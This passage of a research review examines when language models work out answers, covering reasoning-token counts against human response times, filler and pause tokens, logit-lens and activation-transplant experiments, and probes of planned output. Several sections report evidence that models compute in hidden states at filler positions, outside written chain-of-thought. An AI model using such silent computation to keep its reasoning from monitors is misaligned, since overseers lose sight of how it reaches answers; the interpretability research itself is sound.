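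This is reasonable evidence that the path through the layers contains information about human difficulty that the endpoint lacks. The evidence is uneven, though, because many combinations of model, measure and human behaviour showed almost no relation. The researchers also count any Bayes factor above 1 as an improvement, and a value just above 1 is very weak support. Larger models predicted human behaviour better on syllogisms but worse on animal categories, so no single kind of model has layers that come closest to human time.

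The method covers only the pass that predicts the first token of the answer. It can show that a decision came late in that pass, but not whether the model kept computing at later positions. It is indirectly relevant to staged production, because if the model reaches an answer in one of its last layers, later passes have few layers left in which to use it.

### Counting reasoning tokens

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda and colleagues, 2025) compares how long people took to solve problems with how many tokens reasoning models wrote before answering the same problems. Hu and Wang report the main figures for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Token counts and response times had an average correlation of 0.57 within a task and a correlation of 0.97 across the seven tasks, though the latter used only one point per task. Arithmetic took people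 the least time and models the fewest tokens. Puzzles that require finding the rule that transforms a grid of coloured squares took the most of both.

A long problem takes people longer to read and gives a model more to write about, so length alone can produce such a correlation. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) controlled for length. In the study, 120 people and eight models chose the better of two explanations for a pair of events. In one problem, the events are that Alec works at a renaissance fair and that the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The possible explanations are that his phone rang during a performance or that he jumped up in front of everyone. Arthur chose this task because the form of a problem gives no clue to its difficulty, whereas a model could learn that certain kinds of syllogism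 call for long answers.

Length had a correlation of 0.67 with human response times. With length held constant, the correlation between token counts and response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across the seven reasoning models. It was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained for reasoning but was told to think step by step. That was not reliably lower than R1's 0.33, so the correlation may not depend on training for reasoning.

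Other critics doubt that the token count measures effort at all. Vankov and colleagues (2026), whose objections Hu and Wang discuss, found that changing the effort setting hardly affected accuracy in five of six tasks, and that models write long passages even for 2 + 2. They suspect that models have learned to be verbose. Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are evidence against models padding every answer equally. People took reliably longer over sums with carrying when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning followed the same pattern.

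Hu and Wang also claim that the match with human times stays the same at every effort level. That claim is weaker because their statistical tests were inconclusive and, on arithmetic, the effort setting hardly changed the token counts.

In some tasks, the correspondence does not hold. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared language-model token counts with human response times for 50 items made from invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more tokens for the items that took people longer, but the results as a whole did not support a general link.

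### What a correlation with human times shows

When a model uses more tokens on the problems that take people longer, the same problems require more work from both. This is informative because nobody trained the models to match human timing. But people and models may still solve the problems differently. Dujmović (2026) used an analogy of a bird and a car to argue that similar behaviour in two systems does not imply a shared mechanism. De Varda and colleagues accept this and defend only the claim that the same problems require more work from both.

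The correlation between how long people take and how much models write is incomplete even as a description of effort. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data from the same line of research to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On puzzles with coloured grids, models wrote more about the problems that took people longer, with modest rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas models that failed a puzzle tended to write more than models that solved it. Wang suggests that people sometimes give up early. The models' failed reasoning contained more hedging, such as "wait" and "hmm", even at equal length. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models, not between runs of one model. The contrast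 was less clear in a task on relations between objects, where correct answers also came with longer reasoning when Wang analysed the models separately.

Token counts have a more basic limitation as evidence of when a model works out its answer, because the reasoning is itself output. A model might write 2,000 tokens because it is still searching for the answer, or because it has learned to write a long justification for an answer it settled on at the start, and the count would be the same either way.

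### What only a model allows

The lack of a reaction time matters less because researchers can run experiments on models that are impossible with people. A student who has added 45 and 34 once will remember the answer the next time, so psychologists compare different problems or different people. With a model, a researcher can repeat a run from exactly the same starting point and change only one thing. Hu and Wang, for instance, always took the most probable token so that a repeated run would give the same text, though small rounding differences can still arise between machines.

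A single repeatable run may not be typical of the model, though. Arthur compared one with the average of 25 runs in which GPT-OSS-20B sampled its words at random, and the correlation with human times rose from 0.41 for the single run to 0.55 for the average. Averaging random runs gives a better estimate of how hard a question usually is for the model, but exact replay is useful for comparing two versions of the same run.

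The researcher can also change one internal state and leave the rest alone. Maar and colleagues gave Gemma2 9B, an open model from Google, a first line ending in "wing", and the model continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they added a vector for the sound "-ight" to the hidden state at one token near the end of the first line, the model instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

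Another of their tests can't be run on people, because a speaker can't forget the beginning of their own poem on request. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line without seeing which rhyme the poem needed. If the model still chose a word with the right sound more often than chance, the earlier words in the line must have been leading toward that rhyme. This happened in all 23 models they tested.

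### Crossing difficulty with delay

With these tools, a researcher can build a version of delayed naming that does not need a clock. She gives a model easy and hard sums. In the immediate condition the next token after the question has to be the answer, and in the delayed condition twenty dots come in between. Since time is useless, she measures accuracy. The quantity of interest is the interaction, which is how much more the delay helps with hard sums than with easy ones:

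interaction = (hard delayed − hard immediate) − (easy delayed − easy immediate)

All the accuracies in this table are invented:

| Hypothesis | Easy, immediate | Easy, delayed | Hard, immediate | Hard, delayed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model settles the answer by the end of the question | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The model goes on working out the answer during the delay | 80% | 82% | 50% | 70% | +18 points |
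| The dots make it clearer that a number should follow | 80% | 85% | 50% | 55% | 0 |
| The dots help all sums equally, but easy sums are near the ceiling | 97% | 98.9% | 50% | 73.1% | +21.2 points |

If the model settles its answer by the end of the question, the dots won't improve its accuracy, even on hard sums, because it has already made its mistakes. If it can keep working during the dots, accuracy should improve most on hard sums, which have the most work left. If the dots help for a reason unrelated to working out the sum, such as a clearer format, accuracy should rise by a similar amount on easy and hard sums.

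A delay that treats all sums alike can produce the large interaction in the last row, so that interaction does not establish that work happens during the delay. Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, which leaves easy sums almost no room to improve. Statisticians often describe accuracy p by its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper limit. In the last row, the delay adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of both kinds of sum. Hard sums move from 0 to 1, or from 50% to 73.1%, and easy sums move from 3.48 to 4.48, or from 97% to 98.9%. The interaction of 21.2 points therefore comes entirely from measuring accuracy in percentages. In the second row, the log-odds rise by 0.13 for easy sums and by 0.85 for hard ones, so the interaction remains on the log-odds scale.

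The reverse happens when accuracy on the hard sums is near zero. If accuracy starts at 2% on hard sums and 80% on easy ones, adding 1 to the log-odds of each raises it to only 5.3% on the hard sums but to 91.6% on the easy ones. The delay would then seem to help mainly with the easy sums.

Both problems occur with real models. Wang left arithmetic out of his comparison because all the reasoning models were at the ceiling, and DeepSeek-V3 solved only 4.5% of the coloured grids. The best protection is to choose questions so that accuracy in both groups starts well away from 0 and 100%, and to record the probability of the correct answer as well as whether the model gave it. An interaction is more convincing still if the delay improves performance on hard questions and worsens it on easy ones, because stretching the scale cannot remove that pattern.

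Sorting the questions carelessly can produce even that pattern. Suppose a model gets 70% of 1,000 equally difficult sums right, and the dots only change at random which ones it gets right. If the researcher labels the 300 sums it failed in the immediate condition "hard", accuracy on those will rise from 0 to about 70% with the dots, while accuracy on the "easy" ones will fall from 100% to about 70%. She therefore has to sort the questions by other evidence, such as human response times. *Think Fast* (2026) offers another measure, the smallest number of reasoning tokens a model used in any correct attempt. When measured with OpenAI's o3-mini, this number had a rank correlation of about −0.7 with accuracy without written reasoning, so it separates easy from hard questions fairly well.

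A test that uses dots needs a control with the same dots placed before the question. Attention only reaches backward, so the model cannot work on the question at those positions, but the prompt is just as long and odd. If dots help only when they come after the question, the benefit more likely comes from computation at the dots. The researcher should also report whether she or the model wrote the dots. Processing them is part of the computation before output if she typed them into the prompt, but they are output if the model wrote them, although the hidden states may be identical in both cases.

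An interaction of zero doesn't prove that the answer was settled early. The model may have had more to work out but been unable to use the dots for it, since that ability depends partly on training. A positive interaction doesn't rule out that the model had prepared an answer and then derived it again. The researcher can test whether the model used the dots by replaying the delayed run and blocking attention from the answer position to the dots, but not to the question. If accuracy on the hard sums falls from 70% back to 50% and accuracy on the easy sums hardly changes, the model was probably using something it had computed at the dots.

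## Does a delay before the answer help, and what is computed during it?

In 2023, large language models performed no better when a row of dots separated the question from the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced written reasoning with periods to test whether reasoning helps only by giving a model more computation, and found no gain over answering at once. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that two commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did equally well on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks with and without such filler. Some recent models do benefit, and two studies from July 2026 examine what happens inside them.

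Researchers delay a model's answer with filler tokens or pause tokens. Filler tokens are ordinary tokens without relevant content, such as dots or a count from 1 to 100. Pause tokens are special tokens added to the vocabulary, which the model learns during training to use as extra steps before it answers.

### Models trained to use a delay

In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) suspected that models have to learn to use extra steps. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 130 million parameters on web text in which pause tokens made up 10% of the positions, and never required the models to predict a pause. They then finetuned each model (trained it further on a single task) with 10 or 50 pause tokens between the question and the answer.

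With pauses in both pretraining and finetuning, the larger model did better than the same model trained without pauses on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, which asks for an answer found in a passage, but only 1 point, from 7.5% to 8.5%, on GSM8k, a set of school math problems. These figures use the better of the two delays for each task, so they slightly overstate the benefit. With pauses only in finetuning, fewer tasks improved, the gains were smaller, and accuracy on GSM8k fell. Adding periods before the answer did not help a model trained in the ordinary way.

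Pretraining with pauses might simply produce a better model, so Goyal and colleagues also finetuned and tested that model without any delay. Clear gains remained on only two tasks, so on most of the others the improvement must have come from the delay itself.

Pfau and colleagues gave a small transformer, with four layers and 34 million parameters, a problem designed to need extra positions, which they filled with dots. The model must decide whether any three digit pairs in a list add up to zero in both places, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. An attention layer compares positions two at a time, but the number of possible triples grows with the cube of the list's length. The dots make the problem manageable because the model can use each one to add a pair in one layer and look for a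 third item that cancels the sum in the next. The final position then only has to check whether a match was found at any dot.

The model solved the problem perfectly with dots but did poorly on longer lists without them, even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only if its training also included written solutions that listed the pair sums, each of which it could compute without the others. It did not learn to use the dots from written solutions in which each step depended on the previous result, as in ordinary reasoning.

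A second problem from the same study shows another reason a delay might help. The researchers disguised every number in the list with a shift, which only the last token of the input specified. The model therefore could not start working on the numbers as it read them. Much the same happens when a question follows a long document. Tokens after the question give the model positions at which it can use both the document and the question. On the shifted-number problem, the small transformer reached 94% with filler and failed without it.

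In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) did obtain gains from finetuning alone, using Google's Gemma models. They suggest that their result differs from the earlier one because they put pauses after every token instead of at random places and gave the first, second and third pause separate identities. They also trained models to output "don't know" when another step would help. The perplexity of Gemma3-4B, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.67 without pauses, 10.36 with three ordinary pauses per token and 10.13 when the model could signal whether it was ready. The step at which a model trained this way stops answering "don't know" can vary from token to token, which gives it something like a reaction time.

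### More width, but no more depth

A delay of M tokens gives a model M more hidden states in every layer, but no more layers. The model can use a hundred filler dots for a hundred separate calculations, but not to pass a result from one dot to the next a hundred times, because each pass takes another layer. Goyal and colleagues describe this as extra width without extra depth. If the model writes M tokens of reasoning instead, the answer can depend on roughly M × L sequential operations, where L is the number of layers.

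Theorists describe the gain in terms of circuits, which pass an input through layers of logic gates. The class AC<sup>0</sup> contains the functions that circuits of a fixed depth can compute with AND, OR and NOT gates, provided the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The class TC<sup>0</sup> also allows gates that output true when most of their inputs are true. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only part of AC<sup>0</sup> without pause tokens, but all of it with enough of them. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, pause tokens let these transformers compute all of TC<sup>0</sup>.

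More dots cannot take a transformer beyond TC<sup>0</sup>. Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer can be translated into a TC<sup>0</sup> circuit of fixed depth, and that adding a polynomial number of dots makes the circuit larger but no deeper. But written reasoning, if it is long enough, can solve problems that theorists place outside TC<sup>0</sup>, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

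Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, also characterize exactly what added positions contribute, for a simplified form of attention. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that such results are robust to differences in precision, width and type of attention. All these theorems concern what some choice of weights could compute, and training may not find those weights. There is some evidence that training can find them in small cases. London and Kanade's two-layer transformers learned to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones when they were trained with pause tokens, but apparently could not without them.

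### How much filler helps large models

Some large models now benefit from filler without being trained to use it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites Ryan Greenblatt's finding that 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together. Outsiders cannot inspect Gemini's hidden states, so the paper studies two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion).

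Each prompt contained five solved examples with filler, then a question, the filler and the word "Answer:". The researchers instructed the model to answer immediately, without reasoning in words. Because the filler was part of the prompt, everything the model computed over it was computed before the model wrote any output. The table gives accuracy without filler and with the best filler reported.

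| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| A letter of an unnamed word | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

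Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2 an easier version of the equations than the other model, so that it had a chance of improving. Choosing the best filler for each task exaggerates the gains a little, but every filler length they tried produced a statistically significant improvement on the equations. Accuracy generally rose with filler length, then levelled off, and declined when the filler became very long.

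DeepSeek V3's accuracy on two facts rose only slightly with counting filler, but many individual answers changed. Of 1,500 answers, 135 went from wrong to right, and many others must have gone from right to wrong for the overall gain to be so small. The improvements still outnumbered the losses by more than chance would explain, according to a statistical test that compares changes in the two directions.

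Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled counting or alphabet tokens worked less well, by about 10 points on the task with one fact. When the researchers put the filler before the question, where the model cannot yet work on the question, accuracy did not improve.

Size alone does not make a model benefit from a delay. Qwen 3 480B, an open model from Alibaba in the same class, improved only from 43% to 47% on the letter task and not at all on addition. Training a model to reason in text does not remove the benefit, either. Kimi K2.5, the successor to Kimi K2, was trained this way, and with its reasoning suppressed it still improved from 39% to 48% on two facts and from 31% to 46% on the equations.

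Kimi K2.5 also benefited when it wrote the filler itself. Its accuracy on the equations was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% after 25 dots and 45.8% after 25 counting tokens. The percentages cover only the 71% of attempts in which the model followed the requested format. In most of the rest, it skipped the dots and answered at once. If it did so more often on certain kinds of problem, the comparison would be slightly biased.

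### What the filler positions contain

Brauer and colleagues first looked at attention. At each position, the attention weights add up to 100%, and the position that predicts the answer gives 70 to 90% of this to the instructions and solved examples. Without filler, DeepSeek V3's attention from this position to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, it falls to 3 or 4% in that layer, while the filler receives 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. The filler positions attend to one another and to the question, which receives 5 to 12% of their attention in the middle layers.

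The filler thus acts as a relay between question and answer. Any added tokens would draw some attention, but a hundred dots drew only a little more than ten did, so the shift in attention does not depend simply on the number of tokens. However, attention weights show only where information could flow, not what that information is.

To see what it is, the researchers applied the logit lens to the sums of two facts. At every layer and position, they checked whether the highest-ranked number was the first atomic number, the second or the sum. They found all three at different places in the problems that DeepSeek V3 solved correctly with ten dots:

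| Value | Position where it is clearest | Layer | Problems in which it ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | The label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The position that predicts the answer | 59 | 88.5% |

Even with a delay, the model seems to retrieve one fact, then the other, and add them only at the end. The first number is clearest before the dots begin, so part of this work does not depend on them. The sum appears just below layer 60, where the logit lens reads the model's output. That is too high in the network for later positions to make much use of it.

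Without filler, the sum was again clear at the position that predicts the answer, but both atomic numbers were harder to read there and did not have separate positions. When the model got a problem wrong, the atomic numbers were still readable but the sum was missing. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model usually fails at adding rather than remembering. In the letter task for capitals, however, the name was less often readable when the model answered wrongly, so some of those errors probably began with retrieval.

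The researchers also tested whether someone could recover these values without knowing them in advance. They summed the logit-lens scores over all filler positions in the upper half of the network and gave the 50 highest-ranked tokens to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. One such list included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "93" and "5", which points to neptunium and boron. Claude Sonnet named the hidden values correctly in 82 to 94% of problems, depending on the task and model. When given the list from a different problem, it was right about 1% of the time, so guessing likely numbers does not explain its accuracy.

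However, the method relied partly on the words in the lists. When they were removed and only the numbers remained, its success rate on DeepSeek V3's sums of two facts fell from 82.3% to 36.4%. The question already names the elements, so the method is partly detecting words from the question. The hidden states also contain the atomic numbers, but often less prominently than the headline figure suggests.

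### Moving filler states from one question to another

Even if a number can be read from a model's activations, the model may not use it in its answer. Brauer and colleagues tested this by transplanting parts of the KV cache, a form of activation patching. Suppose one question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, and another asks for Søren Kierkegaard's age at death plus 93. The researchers run both questions, then rerun the Mozart question with the keys and values that the Kierkegaard run stored at the filler positions (the dots). The Mozart question itself stays in place. If the model relies on what it prepared at the dots, its answer should move from 128 (35 + 93) toward 135 (42 + 93).

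The transplant experiment used 500 pairs of questions and a hundred dots. In DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible next tokens, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. On the equations, the other equation's answer rose from 236th to 15th place, but the model gave it in only 6.4% of 409 pairs. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of pairs, so the transplant more often disrupted the original calculation than replaced it.

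For the sums of two facts, the researchers also transplanted only some positions. Each pair of questions shared one element and differed in the other. With 50 dots, the filler region covered 53 positions. Using the logit lens, the researchers could read the first atomic number at 12 of them and the second at 16.

| What differs between the questions | Positions transplanted | Rise of the other answer in the ranking | Full swaps |
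|---|---|---|---|
| First element | All 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| First element | The 12 where its number is readable | 65 places | 4.4% |
| First element | The other 41 | 12 places | 0.0% |
| Second element | All 53 | 58 places | 2.8% |
| Second element | The 16 where its number is readable | 49 places | 1.1% |
| Second element | The other 37 | 12 places | 0.2% |

Most of the effect comes from the positions where the logit lens reveals the number. This is good evidence that the model uses the information the lens decodes there, because the positions were chosen without regard to the effect of a transplant. Disturbance alone does not explain the result, since disturbing three times as many positions where the number was not readable had far less effect.

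The low rate of full swaps suggests that filler states influence the answer but don't determine it alone. In most cases the model still ranked some other answer highest, often its original one, since it has direct access to the original question and to other states computed from it. A transplant also creates a conflict that never arises in normal use, between a question about Mozart and a prepared value for Kierkegaard, so the result may understate how much the model relies on the filler when the two agree.

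### Filler and written reasoning

The model might use the dots for a hidden version of written reasoning, working through one step per dot. Brauer and colleagues compared dots with written reasoning on the equations, where each step produces its own number. In one problem, the variable bec is 50, and the model needs the variable cad, which depends on bec. It has to double 50 to get 100, subtract 21 to get 79 for cad, double 79 to get 158, and subtract 29 to get the answer, 129.

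The researchers applied the logit lens to DeepSeek V3 on 500 problems in each of three conditions. Without filler, the values all appeared at the position that predicts the answer, with the early steps in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots as filler, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the filler positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

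Filler therefore looks more like the ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like reasoning without words, as the theory of added width predicts. The evidence is a visual comparison of averages on one task, and Brauer and colleagues do not claim it proves that the two methods are different algorithms.

More surprisingly, the gain was by far the largest on the equations, whose steps depend on one another. Dots cannot let a model carry out a longer chain of dependent steps than its layers allow. But DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of the problems without filler, so the chain is short enough for one pass. The dots may help in another way, for instance by letting the model work out several variables in parallel and find the relevant one among the distractors. The theorems do not rule this out, and no experiment has tested it directly.

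The filler positions do more than repeat the problem. When the researchers pooled the scores across the filler, the middle value (79 in the example) was among the five highest-ranked numbers in 95% of problems, and the final answer was in 65%. The starting value (50) was among them in only 22%, even though it appears in the prompt. If the filler positions only repeated the problem, the starting value would rank above the other two.

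### Does filler change how the model treats the task?

Filler could also help even if the model does no work on the question while processing it. Filler changes how the prompt looks, moves the answer further from the question and draws attention away from other tokens, and any of these might lead the model to handle the task differently. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports supporting evidence from Shi and colleagues (2025), who traced gains from meaningless tokens to a shift in activations and reproduced the gains by changing the activations directly.

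Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, digits of pi and Fibonacci numbers, and studied Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B most closely. They used three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, evaluating expressions with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. The filler sequence was the same for every problem, so it could not contain information about the answer.

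With ten solved examples in the prompt, every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables. None helped it with nested arithmetic, where its accuracy without filler was only about 11%. On multiplication, the result depended on the kind of filler and the number of examples. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered accuracy when there were no examples but raised it when there were ten. In one comparison without examples, 13 of the 17 kinds of filler lowered accuracy, but with two examples all 17 raised it, by 3.0 points on average.

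The effect depends on the type of filler, which is a problem for the simplest version of the computational explanation, in which only the number of positions matters. The explanation could still be right, because the hidden state at each filler position starts from the token there, and some tokens may leave a more usable state than others. This difference between tokens doesn't explain the reversal between no examples and ten as easily. Without examples, a long string of random digits may confuse the model about what it should write.

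Such confusion can make a model stop following the format of its examples. Qwen3.5-397B, a newer and larger model, solved 90.6% of the multiplications with ten examples and no filler. Filler made up of the names of animals, fruits or colours reduced this to almost zero, while Fibonacci numbers raised it by 1.5 percentage points. As its score collapsed, the model wrote long outputs instead of the short answers the examples called for, so the score no longer measured how well it could multiply.

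In a further test, the system prompt included a hidden instruction to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. With counting filler, Claude Opus 4.5 followed this instruction 44.5% of the time, up from 33.5%, with no loss of accuracy on even products. Baherwani and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was silently working out a property of an answer it had not yet written. But a product is odd exactly when both factors are, so the model only has to check the last digit of each factor. With Qwen3-235B, the same filler raised compliance from 0% to 98.8%, but accuracy on even products dropped substantially. A jump that large looks more like a change in which instruction the model attends to than like better arithmetic.

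Counting from 1 to 100 helped some of the 13 models much more than others. Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 points on nested arithmetic and 10.0 on multiplication. Kimi K2.5 gained nothing on nested arithmetic, although filler had helped it by 15 points on the equations of Brauer and colleagues, so the benefit varies even between similar tasks for the same model. On multiplication, Kimi K2.5 gained only 3.1 points, but it started at 92.0%, compared with 71.8% for Opus 4.5. On the log-odds scale, which allows for the ceiling, the two models' multiplication gains are nearly equal, at 0.52 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.57 for Opus 4.5.

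The largest gain in the comparison, 30.0 points on nested arithmetic for Claude Opus 4.6, is probably not an effect of the filler. The researchers could not write the beginning of this model's answer through Anthropic's interface, and in about 90% of cases the model reasoned in words despite the instructions. They discarded those outputs, and the problems that remained were probably easier. With Opus 4.5, they could prevent written reasoning by beginning the answer with "Answer:" themselves, which lowered the model's measured accuracy with filler from 67.4% to about 57%.

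### Controls that separate the two explanations

To find out whether the model works on the question at the filler positions, a researcher has to keep the filler and change what it can contain. Comparing accuracy with and without filler, or between easy and hard questions, cannot show whether it does.

| Control | If the model works on the question at the filler positions | If filler only changes how the model treats the task |
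|---|---|---|
| Put the filler before the question | The gain disappears | The gain may remain |
| Block attention from the filler to the question | The gain disappears | The gain remains |
| Exchange filler states between questions that have the same filler | The answer moves toward that of the other question | The answer stays as it was |
| Replace the filler states with their average over many questions | The gain disappears | The gain remains |

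The first control, which puts the filler before the question, favours the view that models compute during the filler, as the results for DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Opus 4.5 show. On multiplication, Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points when the filler (the word "pause" repeated) followed the question and only 1.6 when it came before. But moving the filler also removes it from just before the answer, where it might act as a cue that a considered answer should follow. The smaller gain could therefore come from losing that cue.

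Blocking attention avoids this weakness because it leaves the filler in place. Baherwani and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-235B on multiplication. Without solved examples, counting as filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The filler positions could not have computed anything about the two numbers, so the gain must have another source. They suggest that the cause is a redistribution of attention or an effect of position. With ten solved examples and random numbers as filler, blocking attention to only the question did not remove the gain either.

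These differences are small, and the model's accuracy without filler or examples varied between about 40% and 57% across sets of runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Even so, nothing in the results suggests that Qwen3-235B uses the filler to multiply.

A model may work out the answer during the filler when its task is to count variables. Baherwani and colleagues compared two kinds of filler on this task and found that animal names helped a great deal, while Fibonacci numbers helped little. Probes trained on the model's average state across the filler predicted the correct answer 70% of the time with animal names and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing.

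Baherwani and colleagues also copied hidden states from the animal run into the Fibonacci run at all filler positions, one layer at a time, in a model with 94 layers. Copying at layer 0 closed 95% of the accuracy gap, as expected, since this amounts to swapping the filler words themselves. The effect was still complete at layer 30, fell to about half at layer 50 and vanished by layer 70. They conclude that the benefit arises in the early layers. The results also suggest that the answer draws on the filler mainly between layers 30 and 70. But both runs of each problem contained the same question, so the experiment cannot show whether the useful states carried information about the question or only about the kind of filler.

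The transplants in DeepSeek V3 show that the model computes something about the question at the filler positions and uses it. The two questions had identical filler and differed only in content. A change in how the model treats the task would be the same for the Mozart and Kierkegaard questions, so transplanting it could not move the answer from one to the other. It is less certain that this computation produces the gain in accuracy. With filler present, the model reads less from the question directly, and the dots may partly carry information that it would otherwise have read there.

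Blocking attention from DeepSeek V3's filler dots to the question in the equation task would help settle the matter. If accuracy fell from 61% to about 31%, the gain would depend on computation at the dots. If it stayed near 61%, the route through the dots that the transplants revealed would add nothing to accuracy. A fall far below 31% would be harder to interpret, but it would probably mean that the model had come to depend on information passed through the dots and could not go back to using the question directly.

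## Do a model's states before the first word reveal what it will write later?

In the filler experiments, the model's answer was a single number or word that came right after the hidden states researchers examined. Most output is longer. A story might not name its animal until the twentieth word, and an explanation might not reach its conclusion until the end. Researchers use probes to test whether the hidden states before the first word already contain information about such later content. The probes often do much better than guessing, but this doesn't always mean the model has settled on what it will write.

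### Building a probe for future output

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has chosen an animal for a story before it starts writing. She gives the model several hundred opening sentences, each with an instruction to continue the story and introduce an animal. For each prompt, she saves the hidden state at the last position, where the model predicts its first token. She then lets the model write and labels the saved state with the animal the model introduced.

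She trains the probe on most of these pairs, uses some of the rest to choose the probe's size and the layer it reads, and scores the probe on the remainder. If four animals are equally common, guessing gets 25% right. If the model wrote about a fox in 90% of stories, a probe that always predicted "fox" would score 90% without reading the hidden state, so she has to balance the animals or compare the probe's score with that 90%.

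The first token must not reveal the answer either. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, 2025) give the example of a model that answers yes-or-no questions in either French or English. A probe could tell "oui/non" answers from "yes/no" answers just by detecting the language. To avoid such shortcuts, they had the model explain before it chose an answer, and they left out stories in which an animal appeared in the first two words.

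### A few tokens ahead

This line of work began with predictions over a shorter range. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tried to predict up to three tokens beyond the next one from single hidden states of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, taken from ordinary text. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the state at "in" leads to "New", and the study tested whether such a state also contains information about "York".

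Transplanting a model's state into an unrelated prompt worked better than linear probes. The prompt consisted of ten artificial tokens tuned to bring out the information in the state. At its best layer, this method predicted later tokens with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model, which relies only on how often one token follows another.

These figures somewhat overstate how much the hidden state reveals about later tokens. The researchers tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and such text is easier to predict. In the transplant method, the model also received the tokens in between, so it had both the state from "in" and the word "New" when it predicted "York". Accuracy on the token after next was 95% when GPT-J's confidence in the next token was at least 90%, but only 26% when it was below 30%. Fixed phrases probably account for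 much of this. A state that predicts the first word of a phrase will usually help to predict the second, whether or not training has made the model prepare the second word in advance.

### Whole responses

Dong and colleagues looked much further ahead, at properties of the whole response. They tested eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of them trained to follow instructions, and had each model write its most probable token at every step.

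| What the probe predicts | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | Answer a general question | Not applicable |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a math problem in numbered steps | Not applicable |
| Animal in a story | Add one sentence with a new animal character | 25% |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose one of five options | 20% |
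| "Answer confidence" | Analyse a hard question, then choose an option | 50% |
| "Factual consistency" | Discuss a claim, then support it or express doubt | 50% |

The last two names are misleading. For both, the probe predicts whether the model's answer will be correct, not how sure the model is.

Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. All four kinds of category prediction beat guessing. The predicted lengths and step counts followed the actual ones closely for the instruction-trained models and more loosely for the others. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment. On Llama-3-8B, their probes reached an F1 score (a measure close to accuracy when the categories are balanced) of 0.6 to 0.7, similar to the original result. Their test set had only about 120 stories.

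The probes also worked, though less accurately, on datasets they weren't trained on, such as a second collection of math problems, so they must have learned more than patterns specific to one dataset. Small probes were enough, with eight hidden units for predicting correctness, 16 for length and steps, and 32 for animals and multiple-choice answers.

Dong and colleagues tested whether model size affects how well length and animals can be predicted, using models of up to 72 billion parameters. Predictions were better for larger models within each family, but size did not reliably predict accuracy across families. Hanna and Ameisen found no steady improvement with animals even within one family. The Qwen-3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters scored near 0.6, while the others, including the 14-billion-parameter model, stayed below 0.5. Larger models also have longer hidden states, which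 give a probe more numbers to use, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean that the model plans further ahead.

### How predictability changes as the response proceeds

Dong and colleagues also applied their probes for animals and correctness at evenly spaced points in the response. Prediction was good at the start, worse in the middle and better again toward the end. They suggest that a model begins with an outline of the whole response, then concentrates on local wording, and that the outcome becomes clearer again as the text accumulates.

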